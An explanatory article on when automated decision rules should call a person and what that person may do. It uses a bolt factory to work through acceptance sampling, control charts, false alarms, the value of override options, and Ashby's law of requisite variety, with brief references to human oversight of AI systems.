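# Human escalation and override in automated decision rules when operating conditions change

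## What are automated decision rules, escalation and override?

Many organisations let a fixed procedure make their routine decisions and keep a person on hand for the rest. For example, a plant that makes steel bolts packs them in lots of a thousand, and a machine measures the diameter of 80 bolts from each lot. A computer accepts the lot for shipment if no more than two of the 80 are too thick for their nuts, and otherwise rejects it. The computer also keeps a running record of the readings and calls an engineer when they jump or drift in a way that ordinary variation would seldom produce.

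The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. In the plant, that function is choosing what to do with each lot. An *automated decision rule* is a fixed procedure that turns measurements into an action without a person choosing each time. The plant's rule uses a count and a limit, while other rules are models trained on millions of past cases. A rule's *option set* is the list of actions it is able and allowed to take. The plant's rule can only accept or reject a lot, but the engineer can also hold it back, measure it again with another instrument, have every bolt checked or stop the press. The *operating conditions* are the circumstances in which the plant uses the rule, including the wear on the press and the gauge, the steel that the supplier sends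 and the mix of orders.

*Escalation* means that the system hands a case to a person because the case meets a stated condition. The *escalation threshold* is the value at which the computer calls the engineer, and a *false alarm* is a call made when nothing relevant has changed. In an *override*, a person replaces the rule's decision with another, whether or not the system escalated the case. Escalation and override can each happen without the other. The engineer may answer a call, inspect the lot and agree with the computer's decision. She may also notice that a bolt in the warehouse feels wrong and pull a lot that the computer had accepted without calling her.

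The engineer also takes time to arrive, so the plant needs a *fallback action* for the system to take while it waits for a person or cannot reach one. Auburn University's course notes on statistical process control prescribe a strict one. When a sample point goes outside its limits, the process must stop while the operator looks for a cause. A plant could instead keep the press running and either set the new lots aside or continue shipping them. If the engineer is forty minutes away, continuing to ship may send out several bad lots.

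The same pattern is common outside factories. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of insurers whose systems handle routine claims and send only the unusual ones to human claims processors. Card companies similarly pass purchases that look out of character to a human operator, who telephones the card holder to ask about them. The call provides *private information*, meaning relevant information that a person has and the rule lacks. Much of the case for involving people at all rests on such information.

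### Asking first, stepping in, and stopping

The engineer's role in relation to the rule determines how much of her day the system takes up. Suppose the plant finishes 50 lots in an eight-hour shift and she needs six minutes to review each one.

If the computer needs approval before it acts, it proposes a verdict on each lot and waits for a reviewer to confirm it. At six minutes each, fifty reviews take five hours. Lots pile up while the reviewer is at lunch, and nothing ships when she is ill. In return, someone checks every lot before it ships, though the check can become a formality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the reviewer's agreements for rubber-stamping and asking her for a written reason whether she agrees or disagrees.

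If instead the computer acts and the engineer may intervene, lots ship without waiting for her. Two calls a day at twenty minutes each take forty minutes. But before the truck leaves, she also has to notice any bad lots the computer did not flag. If she reviews the day's decisions the next morning, she can order a recall, but that is worse than keeping the lot in the warehouse.

People who write about AI oversight call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a person in the loop is constitutive, because the process yields no output without her. A person on the loop is corrective in their taxonomy, because she stands outside the normal causal chain and can prevent, change or override its output. Staff at the plant will therefore notice within minutes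 if an in-the-loop engineer is missing, but the plant can go on shipping bolts for weeks while an on-the-loop engineer is absent or inattentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for any approach in which people actively take part in a system's operation, including by labelling data.

The third arrangement gives the person only a stop button. It takes almost no attention per lot, so one supervisor can cover several presses. But each use is disruptive because the button stops every lot at once. An hour's halt holds up six lots, most of them probably sound. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people therefore avoid emergency stops and either let a doubtful process run or find a way around it. His example is the automatic brake assistant in trucks. Cars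 that cut in from a slip road can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the assistant off before such places and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so.

Herrmann also ranks interventions by the mental effort they take, and the easy end of his scale fits the plant well. Postponing one lot takes little thought. Overruling the verdict on a lot takes somewhat more, and tightening the limit for one afternoon more still, because the engineer has to foresee what the new limit will do. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on users. All his interventions are temporary, unlike a permanent change to the rule. An engineer who overrules the computer on every lot from one supplier ought to have the rule changed.

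A plant can use different arrangements for different decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests basing oversight on the stakes, with people approving each decision above a certain value and monitoring those below it. It adds a more distant role, "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. A manager in this role can oversee a very large operation but learns late about harm in any single case.

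### Exceptions before computers

The idea of reserving human attention for exceptions goes back at least to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". Under the "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911; first published in 1903), a manager receives only condensed, comparative summaries. An assistant reviews these first and points out exceptions to past averages or to the standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see in a few minutes how things are going, and has time left for policy and for studying the "character and fitness" of the important men under him. Taylor contrasts this with a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who initials each one in the belief that this keeps him in touch with the business.

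Taylor relied on a human assistant to pick out exceptions. The assistant might notice something odd that no standard covered, which a threshold in a computer cannot do. Taylor's principle also defines exceptions as departures from a standard, so it works only while that standard stays right.

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), the economist and artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon distinguished "programmed" from "nonprogrammed" decisions, in a passage reproduced in Gorry and Morton's *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971). Decisions are programmed to the extent that they are repetitive and routine and have a definite procedure, so that nobody has to treat each one afresh. They are nonprogrammed to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and consequential". Simon meant the two types as ends of a continuum. He gives three reasons why a ready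 method may be missing: the problem has not arisen before, its nature is elusive or complex, or it matters so much that it deserves a custom-tailored treatment. Similar reasons appear in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of software agents built on language models, which lists irreversible operations and low confidence among the signals that make an agent halt and ask for human input.

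Taylor's test is how far a figure lies from normal, and Simon's is whether a procedure exists, so the two can disagree. A sample with nine thick bolts is far from normal, but the plant has a procedure for it, which is to reject the lot. When a damaged gauge makes a lot's readings look ordinary, the lot needs judgement, but nothing in the readings shows this.

Gorry and Morton use Simon's division of a decision into intelligence (finding out that something calls for a decision), design (working out possible actions) and choice. In simple stock control, formulas can do all three. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to order, and the order goes out. In other problems, intelligence is hard and the rest is fairly easy. On the bolt plant's worst days, the hard part is finding out that a gauge is worn, since anyone can then replace it.

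The economist Luis Garicano gave an economic rationale for escalation in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). He showed that when it is costly to match a problem with someone who knows how to solve it, a hierarchy based on knowledge is a natural arrangement. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the rarer or harder ones. This avoids the cost of training every worker to solve rare problems, and specialists use their knowledge often enough to repay the cost of learning it.

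The arithmetic of such a hierarchy is short. Let each of n workers meet one problem a day and solve a share F of them, and let each question cost the specialist a fraction h of her day. Her day is full when

n × h × (1 − F) = 1.

If each worker faces one problem a day and solves 95 per cent of them without help, a specialist who takes a tenth of a day to answer each question can serve 200 workers. If conditions change and the workers can solve only 80 per cent, she can serve 50. A fall of 15 percentage points in the share of problems workers solve therefore cuts the number of workers she can serve by three quarters.

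*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys later work that applied the model to wages, trade and the growth of firms, and reports that the empirical literature, then still young, had confirmed many of the model's main implications. That evidence comes from organisations made of people, where a worker who cannot solve a problem usually knows it and asks someone else. The plant's rule produces a decision on every lot, even when it has no good basis for one, so someone has to add a separate step that refers those lots to a person.

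### Errors that arrive together

Kaliardos and Hansman (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, a study of how to divide work between people and machines, attribute the weakness of fixed rules to timing. Designers settle a well-defined rule before anyone uses it, so the rule serves its purpose only in the environment they assumed. If they leave part of a decision to judgement, somebody can make that part during operation, when the actual environment is visible. However, the designers then no longer control, or know exactly, how that part will be decided.

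A rule can have this weakness and still have a good average record. Suppose the plant's rule judges 50 lots a day and, over a year of 250 working days, gives the wrong verdict on 250 lots, or 2 per cent. The plant could report 98 per cent accuracy whether the errors were spread across the year or concentrated on a few days. If they were independent accidents, they would average about one a day, and a day with five or more would occur roughly once in 300 working days. The same total could also come from five days on which the gauge was off and all 50 verdicts were wrong, with no errors on the other 245.

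The difference lies in the spread. If each of n verdicts is wrong with probability p, and the errors on any two lots in a day have correlation ρ, the variance of the day's number of errors is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

With 50 lots and p = 0.02, the mean is one bad lot whether errors are independent (ρ = 0) or always occur together (ρ = 1). The standard deviation is about one lot in the first case and seven in the second. A customer service desk that can handle one bad lot a day copes well in a plant with independent errors but fails in one where errors occur together.

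The second pattern has ordinary causes. NIST's *Remedial actions*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, lists causes of abnormal readings in a measurement process. Some, such as a chance failure, a set-up mistake or a recording error, affect a single measurement, and the remedy is to discard it. Others, such as damage to the process's reference objects, wear or a build-up of dirt, shift the bias and so push every later reading in the same direction.

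Suppose the jaws of the bolt plant's gauge wear down, so it measures bolts as thinner than they are, and the press operator uses the same gauge to set the press. The bolts come out too thick, but the readings look normal and the computer accepts lot after lot. On an ordinary day, a few wrong rejections and a few wrong acceptances partly offset each other in the totals, but here every error is a wrong acceptance. The running record shows nothing unusual, so the engineer gets no call.

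Other changes set off too many calls. Bzik (2024) notes in a column for the standards body ASTM that a single process change can disturb several properties of the product at once and raise more signals than staff can reasonably manage.

Having the engineer confirm each lot also doesn't help much if she reads the gauge's figures off a screen. Baum and Laux distinguish overseers who judge independently of the system from those whose judgement consists partly of what the system shows them. An engineer who relies on the screen repeats the gauge's error 50 times, while one who measures with her own micrometer can catch it on the first lot.

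Anyone who sets up such a system therefore has to decide which cases go to a person and what that person may do. Unusualness is an obvious but imperfect criterion for escalation, since many unusual lots are fine and the worn gauge makes bad lots look normal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that the European Union's AI Act expects overseers to be able to disregard, override and reverse a system's outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that an overseer who finds a risk she cannot deal with can pass it on, for example to the system's developers. The two decisions depend on each other. If the plant calls its engineer when the gauge fails but lets her only accept or reject lots, she has to ship bolts she distrusts or scrap lots that may be sound. Calling her is worthwhile if she may also hold the lots and fetch a second gauge.

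## How does a factory control chart decide when to call a person?

The computer at the bolt plant uses acceptance sampling to accept or reject each lot, and a control chart to decide when to call the engineer.

### Judging a lot from a sample

In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks some of the items in a lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot on the result. Suppose one of the plant's customers takes 50 bolts from each lot and accepts it if at most one is defective. If a share p of the bolts is defective, the chance of acceptance is the chance of finding none plus the chance of finding exactly one:

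(1 − p)^50 + 50 × p × (1 − p)^49.

The probability of accepting a lot that is 1 per cent defective is 0.605 + 0.306, or about 0.91. It falls to 0.28 at 5 per cent and 0.03 at 10 per cent. The customer therefore rejects about one in eleven lots that are 1 per cent defective and accepts more than a quarter of those that are 5 per cent defective.

The plant's own plan, with 80 bolts and a limit of two, separates good lots from bad ones somewhat better. Lowering its limit to one would catch more bad lots but would also reject nearly a fifth of the lots that are 1 per cent defective.

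| Share of bolts defective | Chance of acceptance: 50 bolts, at most 1 defective | 80 bolts, at most 2 defective | 80 bolts, at most 1 defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The computer can apply any of these plans without help, but a person has to choose one. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard, says the choice takes experience, judgement and some knowledge of statistics and the product. The user starts from an "acceptance quality limit", which the standard defines as the worst tolerable average quality over a long series of lots, so a single lot at that level will usually pass.

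### Tightening inspection and stopping it

Several rejected lots in quick succession suggest that production has got worse, while a single rejection may be bad luck. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), usually known as MIL-STD-105E, therefore has rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. Inspection starts at the normal level. Tightened inspection makes it harder for a lot to pass, and reduced inspection saves effort, typically by using smaller samples.

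| Switch | Condition in MIL-STD-105E | Automatic or a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row | Automatic |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass | Automatic |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row pass with few enough defectives in their samples, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable | Judgement, once the counts allow it |
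| Reduced to normal | A lot fails or only narrowly passes, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it | Automatic for the lot results, otherwise judgement |
| Tightened to discontinued | Five lots in total fail during tightened inspection | Automatic |
| Discontinued to tightened | The producer has taken corrective action | Judgement |

Suppose the bolt plant allows two thick bolts in 80 under normal inspection and one under tightened inspection. The press suddenly starts making 5 per cent of its bolts too thick. The normal plan rejects 77 per cent of such lots, so the second rejection comes after 2.6 lots on average. The tightened plan rejects 91 per cent, and its fifth rejection comes about 5.5 lots later. Sampling ends after about eight lots, or 80 minutes of production, and about one of the eight passes.

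The same rules can stop a plant where nothing has changed. If 1 per cent of bolts are always too thick, the normal plan rejects one lot in 21, and inspection tightens about once every 145 lots. In about 12 per cent of the tightened periods, a fifth lot fails before five in a row pass. If the plant never uses reduced inspection, it must stop roughly every 26 working days to look for a deterioration that has not happened. Brown and Rutemiller report in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D* that critics of the previous edition, especially Japanese manufacturers, found its switching rules too severe on suppliers whose goods were of acceptable quality.

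The rules don't let anyone postpone tightening inspection. A supplier that loses money on every rejected lot would often find a reason to wait. ISO describes tightening and discontinuation as "automatic protection" for the consumer, but leaves reduced inspection to the discretion of a "responsible authority". This authority may be the producer, the customer or an independent body, according to ISO's final draft of the standard.

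MIL-STD-105E allows a supplier to return from tightened to normal inspection after five good lots, even if nobody has found the cause of the problem. The Department of Defense's later standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires the supplier to have corrected the cause. Somebody then has to judge whether the correction is real, because counting lots cannot show this.

The US military withdrew MIL-STD-105E in 1995, according to ASTM International, a standards body that reissued the military standard's methods and tables in a civilian one. The third edition of ISO 2859-1 replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart drawn from an earlier edition, has the same counts as MIL-STD-105E for tightening inspection, returning it to normal and stopping it. Moving to reduced inspection requires a "switching score" of at least 30, a running total that rises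 with good lots and returns to zero after a poor one. None of the main changes ISO lists for the 2026 edition concerns tightening or stopping inspection.

The main addition is a procedure for leaving some lots uninspected. After ten lots that meet the criteria, inspectors can check only two in five of a qualified producer's lots, chosen at random, and accept the rest without inspection. This saves work but delays the discovery of a fault. If the bolt plant's defective share jumped to 5 per cent, the first rejection would come after an average of 1.3 lots if inspectors checked every lot, and 3.3 lots if they checked two in five.

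### Building a Shewhart chart

Acceptance sampling responds only after bad bolts have been made. The American physicist Walter Shewhart developed the control chart to detect changes in the process that makes the bolts, and described it in a 1931 book. He distinguished two kinds of causes of variation. *Common causes* are the many small influences that always act on a process, such as slight differences in the steel and vibration in the press. An *assignable cause* is a specific problem that a person could find and remove, such as a cracked die. The chart is meant to call someone only when an assignable cause is likely.

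*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) divides control charting into four phases, the first two of which take place before the chart can call anyone. Staff first decide what to measure, check that the gauge is sound, and choose how to group the readings. If the computer measures four bolts made one after another as one sample, a new coil of steel will show up as a difference between samples and will not inflate the variation within them.

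The engineer then collects a run of past samples and looks for odd ones. She discards those with a cause she can identify and remove, and estimates the mean and spread from the rest. Zwetsloot and colleagues think that people learn most about a process at this stage, and that researchers neglect it. They warn against discarding valid readings just because they look unusual, since that biases the estimates.

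Suppose the engineer finds a mean diameter of 10.00 mm and a standard deviation of 0.02 mm for single bolts. The mean of four bolts varies less than a single bolt does. Its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is

0.02 ÷ √4 = 0.01 mm.

Shewhart's usual limits lie three standard errors on either side of the mean, here at 9.97 and 10.03 mm. The computer plots the mean of four bolts from each lot and calls the engineer when a point falls outside these limits, so they serve as the chart's escalation threshold.

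If the sample means follow a normal distribution and the process is stable, a point falls outside with probability 0.0027. False alarms then come on average once in

1 ÷ 0.0027 ≈ 370 samples.

Statisticians call this figure the *average run length*. At 50 samples a day, the engineer can expect a false alarm every seven or eight working days. SQC Online's *About Control Charts* reports that the British standard uses 3.09 standard errors, which raises the average run length to 500 samples.

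Zwetsloot and colleagues explain that Shewhart at first relied on a theorem that holds for any distribution, rather than on the normal distribution. Under that theorem, at most about 11 per cent of readings from a stable process can fall outside such limits. This guarantee is too weak to plan staffing around, because at 11 per cent the engineer would get five or six false alarms a day. The figure of 370 also depends on her knowing the true mean and spread. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that she would need an impractically large set of past samples to estimate them well enough for the chart to achieve that figure.

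Now suppose that the die wears and the mean diameter rises by one process standard deviation, from 10.00 to 10.02 mm. The upper limit is now only one standard error above the new mean. The chance that a sample mean falls above it is about 0.16, and the chance that one falls below the lower limit is negligible. The average time to detection is therefore

1 ÷ 0.159 ≈ 6.3 samples,

or about an hour of production. Luck makes a large difference here. The first sample after the change triggers a call about one time in six, but one time in eight the chart stays silent for twelve samples or more.

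The plant could detect the change sooner by averaging all 80 bolts it measures for the acceptance test. The limits would then be less than 0.007 mm from the mean, and a rise of 0.02 mm would almost certainly trigger a call on the first lot. But a rise of 0.005 mm, which no customer would notice, would also trigger a call before long. Zwetsloot and colleagues argue that people who know the process should decide which changes matter in practice, and widen the limits where a process is well within its tolerances.

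### Run rules

Shewhart's basic chart tests each point separately, so it is slow to detect small changes. If the mean diameter rises by 0.01 mm, which is one standard error, the average wait for a call is 44 samples, or nearly a full day. Most of the points during that day would lie above the centre line, and a person looking at the chart might well become suspicious.

Run rules turn such suspicions into conditions that a computer can check. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists the best-known set, which calls for a signal when any of these patterns appears:

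- two of the last three points lie between two and three standard errors from the centre, on the same side
- four of the last five points lie between one and three standard errors from the centre, on the same side
- eight points in a row fall on one side of the centre line.

Each rule adds false alarms. In a stable process, a point is as likely to fall above the centre line as below it, so eight in a row on one side will occur as often as eight identical coin tosses in a row, which take 2^8 − 1 = 255 tosses on average to appear. This rule alone therefore produces false alarms more often than the three-standard-error limits do.

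The rules overlap, so their false alarm rates cannot simply be added. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987) solved this problem with Markov chains, a mathematical tool used here to track how far each pattern has progressed. *Shewhart ARL*, a guide from the software company SigmaXL, gives simulated results for a larger set of eight tests, including the basic one. Using all eight instead of the basic test alone shortens the average wait to detect a change of one standard error from 44 samples to about 10, but it also shortens the average interval between false alarms from 370 samples to about 88.

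Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how often the press really changes. Suppose that a rise of 0.01 mm occurs about once in 500 lots. Over that period the basic chart produces one or two false alarms, and the chart with all eight tests produces between five and six. At 20 minutes a call, the extra tests take about an hour and a half of the engineer's time, but she learns of the change 34 lots earlier. If bolts 0.01 mm too thick still fit their nuts, the plant may prefer the basic chart. With all eight tests, only about one call in seven is genuine, which also affects how she treats the calls. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend another way to catch small changes: running a Shewhart chart alongside one that accumulates evidence over time, such as a cumulative sum chart.

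### After the alarm

A signal means only that something may have changed. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore want every chart to have an *out-of-control action plan*, which sets out what staff must do when it signals. Depending on the plant, staff may stop the process for a full investigation or just watch it more closely. Average run length is most useful when the process stops at each signal, but modern manufacturers often can't stop production.

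Under the bolt plant's plan, the press operator might first measure the same four bolts again with a second gauge. If the gauges disagree, the press may be fine, and the engineer has to find out how long the first gauge has been wrong. If they agree, the operator checks the die, the steel and the press setting. The gauge comes first because checking it takes two minutes, while checking the die may take an hour.

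The plan also has to specify which lots to hold. Holding only those made since the last point inside the limits is usually not enough, because a rise of one standard deviation goes unnoticed for six samples on average. To be 95 per cent sure of including every lot made since the rise began, the engineer has to hold about 18 lots, or nearly three hours of production, some of which may already be on a truck.

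If the engineer finds an assignable cause, she corrects it. According to Auburn University's notes, she should then remove the point from the chart so that it doesn't distort the record of normal running, but if she finds no cause, she should treat the signal as a false alarm and keep the point. She may have missed a cause, though, so an engineer with less time to search will record more signals as false alarms.

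The standards are clearer about when a supplier may resume than about who decides. Under MIL-STD-105E, if inspectors sample a lot during production and find too many defectives before it is complete, they reject the portion already made, and staff must find and correct the cause before starting a new lot. Under MIL-STD-1916, the government may stop accepting a product until the supplier has eliminated the causes or made some other acceptable arrangement. Sampling then restarts at the tightened level. The buyer can therefore refuse product, but the supplier still controls the press.

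The plant's action plan should name who may stop the press and who may restart it, and these can be different people. A needless ten-minute stop loses about one lot, but restarting too early can lose every lot until the next signal. The plant might therefore let any operator stop the press but require the engineer's agreement to restart it.

If a chart keeps signalling and no one finds a cause, the chart itself may be out of date. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise users to compare recent data with the original baseline regularly and to update the limits when the fit is poor. Deciding whether to update them also takes judgement. If a new supplier's steel makes every bolt 0.01 mm thicker, the engineer can adjust the press or accept the new average and redraw the limits around it. Redrawing the limits stops the calls even if the real cause is a worn die.

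### Correcting a process that needs no correction

Calling a person too often wastes time and can make the product worse. According to Oregon State University Extension, the main motive for inventing control charts was economic, because people waste time and resources chasing false alarms. The harm is greater if the person who answers the call feels obliged to adjust something.

Take a stable press whose bolts miss the target diameter by a random error e, with variance σ² and no connection between one bolt and the next. If the operator leaves the press alone, the variance of the diameters is σ². Suppose instead that she measures every bolt and moves the setting by the full deviation in the opposite direction. Let s₁ be the distance of the setting from its ideal position when the press makes the first bolt. That bolt misses the target by

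x₁ = s₁ + e₁.

She subtracts x₁ from the setting, which leaves it at

s₂ = s₁ − (s₁ + e₁) = −e₁.

The next bolt then misses by

x₂ = e₂ − e₁.

Each bolt now has its own error plus the reverse of the previous bolt's error. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of x₂ is σ² + σ² = 2σ². The standard deviation rises by 41 per cent, from 0.02 to 0.028 mm.

Suppose a bolt thicker than 10.06 mm does not fit its nut. An untouched press centred on 10.00 mm makes between one and two such bolts in a thousand, and the acceptance plan almost never rejects a lot. When the conscientious operator adjusts the press, it makes about 17 in a thousand, and the plan rejects about 15 per cent of lots.

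The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated the effect by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a target. A person who moves the funnel after each drop to compensate for the last miss scatters the marbles more widely than one who leaves it alone. Placing the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed is even worse, because the errors accumulate, and after 100 drops the variance is 100 times that of a single drop. An operator makes this second mistake if she sets the press to match the most recent bolt.

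Smaller corrections add less variance. If the operator corrects only a fraction k of each deviation, the variance settles at 2σ² ÷ (2 − k), so correcting a fifth adds about 11 per cent. That increase may be acceptable where a process drifts, because small corrections gradually follow the drift. The case against adjustment applies to a stable process, and operators use the control chart to check whether the process is stable.

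### Charts and inspectors in automated plants

Automation has changed the conditions in which these methods work. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that plants now take readings more often and from more sources, and that successive readings are increasingly similar. For instance, a hot afternoon can raise a whole series of readings. Standard limits are designed for independent readings, so they can produce many misleading signals unless someone adapts the method.

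More charts also produce more false alarms. If the bolt plant kept 50 charts, one per measurement, and added a point to each for every lot, it would plot 2,500 points a day. At the usual limits, nearly seven would be false alarms, and at 20 minutes each they would take the engineer more than two hours. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a plant with many charts has to rank its signals so that people deal with the most serious quality problems first, and should set its limits with the overall rate of false alarms in mind.

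They also describe a company that monitors escalator vibration. Early false alarms led the developers to change how they selected and processed the data before charting it. The company expects to keep revising the system as it adds escalators and changes its maintenance policies, so people are needed to maintain the chart as well as to respond to its alarms.

Many electronics factories divide inspection in a similar way. A camera system examines the soldered joints on each circuit board and sends suspect boards to an operator, who decides whether the fault is real. Even a very accurate camera can send her many good boards. If a board has 1,000 joints and the camera wrongly flags one sound joint in 10,000, nearly one good board in ten will reach her. She won't be alerted to defects that the camera misses, so the factory also needs someone to check a random sample of the boards the camera has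 passed.

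## Why is human override worth more when the machine has few options?

Calling the engineer is worthwhile only if she can do better than the computer alone. She may know more about the lot or be able to do things with it that the computer cannot. These advantages have different values, though both are easily called "judgement", and a small calculation can separate them.

### Information and options in one example

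Suppose an inspection alarm goes off at the bolt plant. In 60 per cent of such cases the press tool has drifted and the bolts really are too thick. In the other 40 per cent the gauge is faulty and the lot is good. The machine cannot tell which, and it can only accept the lot or scrap it. Accepting costs the plant $1,000 if the tool has drifted and nothing otherwise. Scrapping costs $100 either way. The expected cost of accepting is therefore

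0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 600,

so the machine scraps the lot, at a cost of 100.

Suppose an engineer can find the true cause without error but has the same two choices. She scraps the lot if the tool has drifted and accepts it if the gauge is faulty. The expected cost falls to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = $60, so her information is worth $40 per alarm.

Suppose instead that nobody learns anything about the cause, but the plant can also re-measure every bolt with a second gauge and rework the thick ones. This costs $30 if the tool has drifted and $10 if the gauge is faulty, because then there is nothing to rework. The expected cost is 0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × $10 = $22, so the extra option is worth $78. An engineer who also knows the cause reworks the thick lots and accepts the good ones, at an expected cost of 0.6 × $30 = $18.

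| Available actions | Expected cost, cause unknown | Expected cost, cause known |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or scrap | $100 | $60 |
| Accept, scrap, or re-measure and rework | $22 | $18 |

In general, if the tool has drifted with probability p, a decision-maker who does not know the cause has to pick one action for both cases, and pays the lowest available value of

p × (cost if drifted) + (1 − p) × (cost if gauge faulty).

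One who knows the cause can pick the cheapest action for each case, and pays

p × (lowest cost if drifted) + (1 − p) × (lowest cost if gauge faulty).

The value of information is the difference between these two amounts for a fixed list of actions. The value of an option is how much either amount falls when that action is added to the list.

The savings from a diagnosis alone and from reworking alone add up to $118, but having both saves only $82. Reworking is cheap whatever the cause, so once it is available, a diagnosis saves just $4 more. Some other options are useless without a diagnosis. Suppose the plant could sell the lot to a customer who uses larger nuts, at a loss of $20 if the bolts are thick and $500 if they are normal and fit loosely. Without a diagnosis, selling would cost $212 on average, so the plant would not do it. With a diagnosis, the option to sell lowers the expected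 cost from $60 to $12.

The engineer who can do everything in the table saves $82 per alarm if the machine can only accept or scrap, and $4 if the machine can also send lots for rework. In general, if the machine chooses well from its list, giving it an action the engineer already had never increases the amount she saves, because the machine's cost falls or stays the same while her best result does not change.

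An extra option also protects against changes in operating conditions. Suppose the tool had drifted in only 5 per cent of past alarms. Accepting then cost $50 on average, and a machine with two options was right to accept. If the share rises to 60 per cent and nobody updates the rule, the average cost of accepting rises to $600 per alarm. For a plant that reworks every suspect lot, the same change raises the cost from $11 to $22.

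### Subtracting the engineer's time and mistakes

If a 20-minute call costs $20 of the engineer's time, calling her about an alarm gains the plant a net $62 when the machine has only two options, but loses it $16 when the machine can also order rework.

Mistakes reduce her value further. Let e be the probability that she names the wrong cause, whichever the true one is. If she follows her diagnosis and can only accept or scrap, the expected cost including her time is

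60 + 580e + 20.

This exceeds the machine's $100 once e passes 3.4 per cent, or about one wrong diagnosis in 29. If she can also order rework, the expected cost is

18 + 586e + 20,

and override stops paying at an error rate of 10.6 per cent. Nearly all the damage comes from accepting thick bolts that she took for good ones.

An engineer who knew she was right 95 per cent of the time would do better still by sending every suspect lot for rework, because accepting a lot is better than reworking it only when the chance of drift is below about 1 per cent. This costs $42 including her time, and her skill at diagnosis no longer matters. A press operator who could order the rework in two minutes would then do nearly as well as the engineer, at a lower cost.

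### Why designers keep the list short

A machine physically cannot perform some actions, such as fetching the second gauge, and designers withhold others that it could perform.

One reason is that a machine with few actions is easier to test. Checking two actions under ten operating conditions takes 20 tests, and checking six takes 60. If the machine can take three actions in a row, the figures rise to 80 and 2,160. Having few actions also makes the machine predictable to the people around it. Warehouse staff at the bolt plant know that a lot is either on its way to the truck or in the scrap bin. If the software could also split, relabel and postpone lots, the staff would need to know about every possibility, and an engineer investigating a complaint would have more to reconstruct.

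A short list of options also limits harm. Accepting a bad lot costs at most $1,000, but a machine that could reset the press might spoil every later lot with one mistake. Developers give AI agents lists of permitted actions for similar reasons. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) describes firms that also restrict their managers, letting division managers approve investments up to a certain size and leaving larger ones to their superiors.

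Giving the machine the missing option is better than paying for overrides if the fault is common enough. In the worked example it is better, since automated rework captures $78 of the $82. Suppose automated rework costs $20,000 to build and test. It saves $16 more per alarm than calling the engineer, so it pays for itself after 1,250 alarms. At two alarms per working day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days, that takes two and a half years. For a fault that occurs once a year, it would take more than a thousand years.

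The objection therefore holds for common exceptions but fails for rare ones, and fails entirely for those that no designer thought of. The value of a longer list of options also depends on the estimates the machine uses to choose from it. Suppose the machine can sell lots to the customer with larger nuts, and a software fault makes it put the chance of drift at 99 per cent when the true figure is 60. It will sell every suspect lot, because the faulty estimate makes selling look slightly cheaper than rework. The real cost is $212 per alarm. Without the option to sell, the same estimate would have led to rework, at $22.

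### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a general limit on what a decision-maker with few actions can achieve, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He pictured regulation as a game played on a table. A disturbance picks the row, the regulator picks a column in response, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so two disturbances that meet the same response always end differently. If the table has r rows and c columns, the number of different outcomes cannot be smaller than

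r ÷ c.

If the regulator is to produce the same outcome in every row, it must use a new column each time, because each column contains that outcome at most once. After c rows it has used every column, so any further row must produce a different outcome.

Suppose the bolt plant has nine kinds of fault and a machine with three responses. The faults will lead to at least three different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the machine can achieve it for at most three of the nine faults. An engineer who adds three more responses raises that maximum to six.

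With the counts on a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction: the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. He also proved a version that uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R).

D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. H_D(R) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. If the regulator picks responses without regard to the disturbance, the last two terms cancel, and having many responses doesn't help. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how much it can regulate. An engineer who knows fifty remedies but has only an accept button and a reject button can pass on at most one bit per lot.

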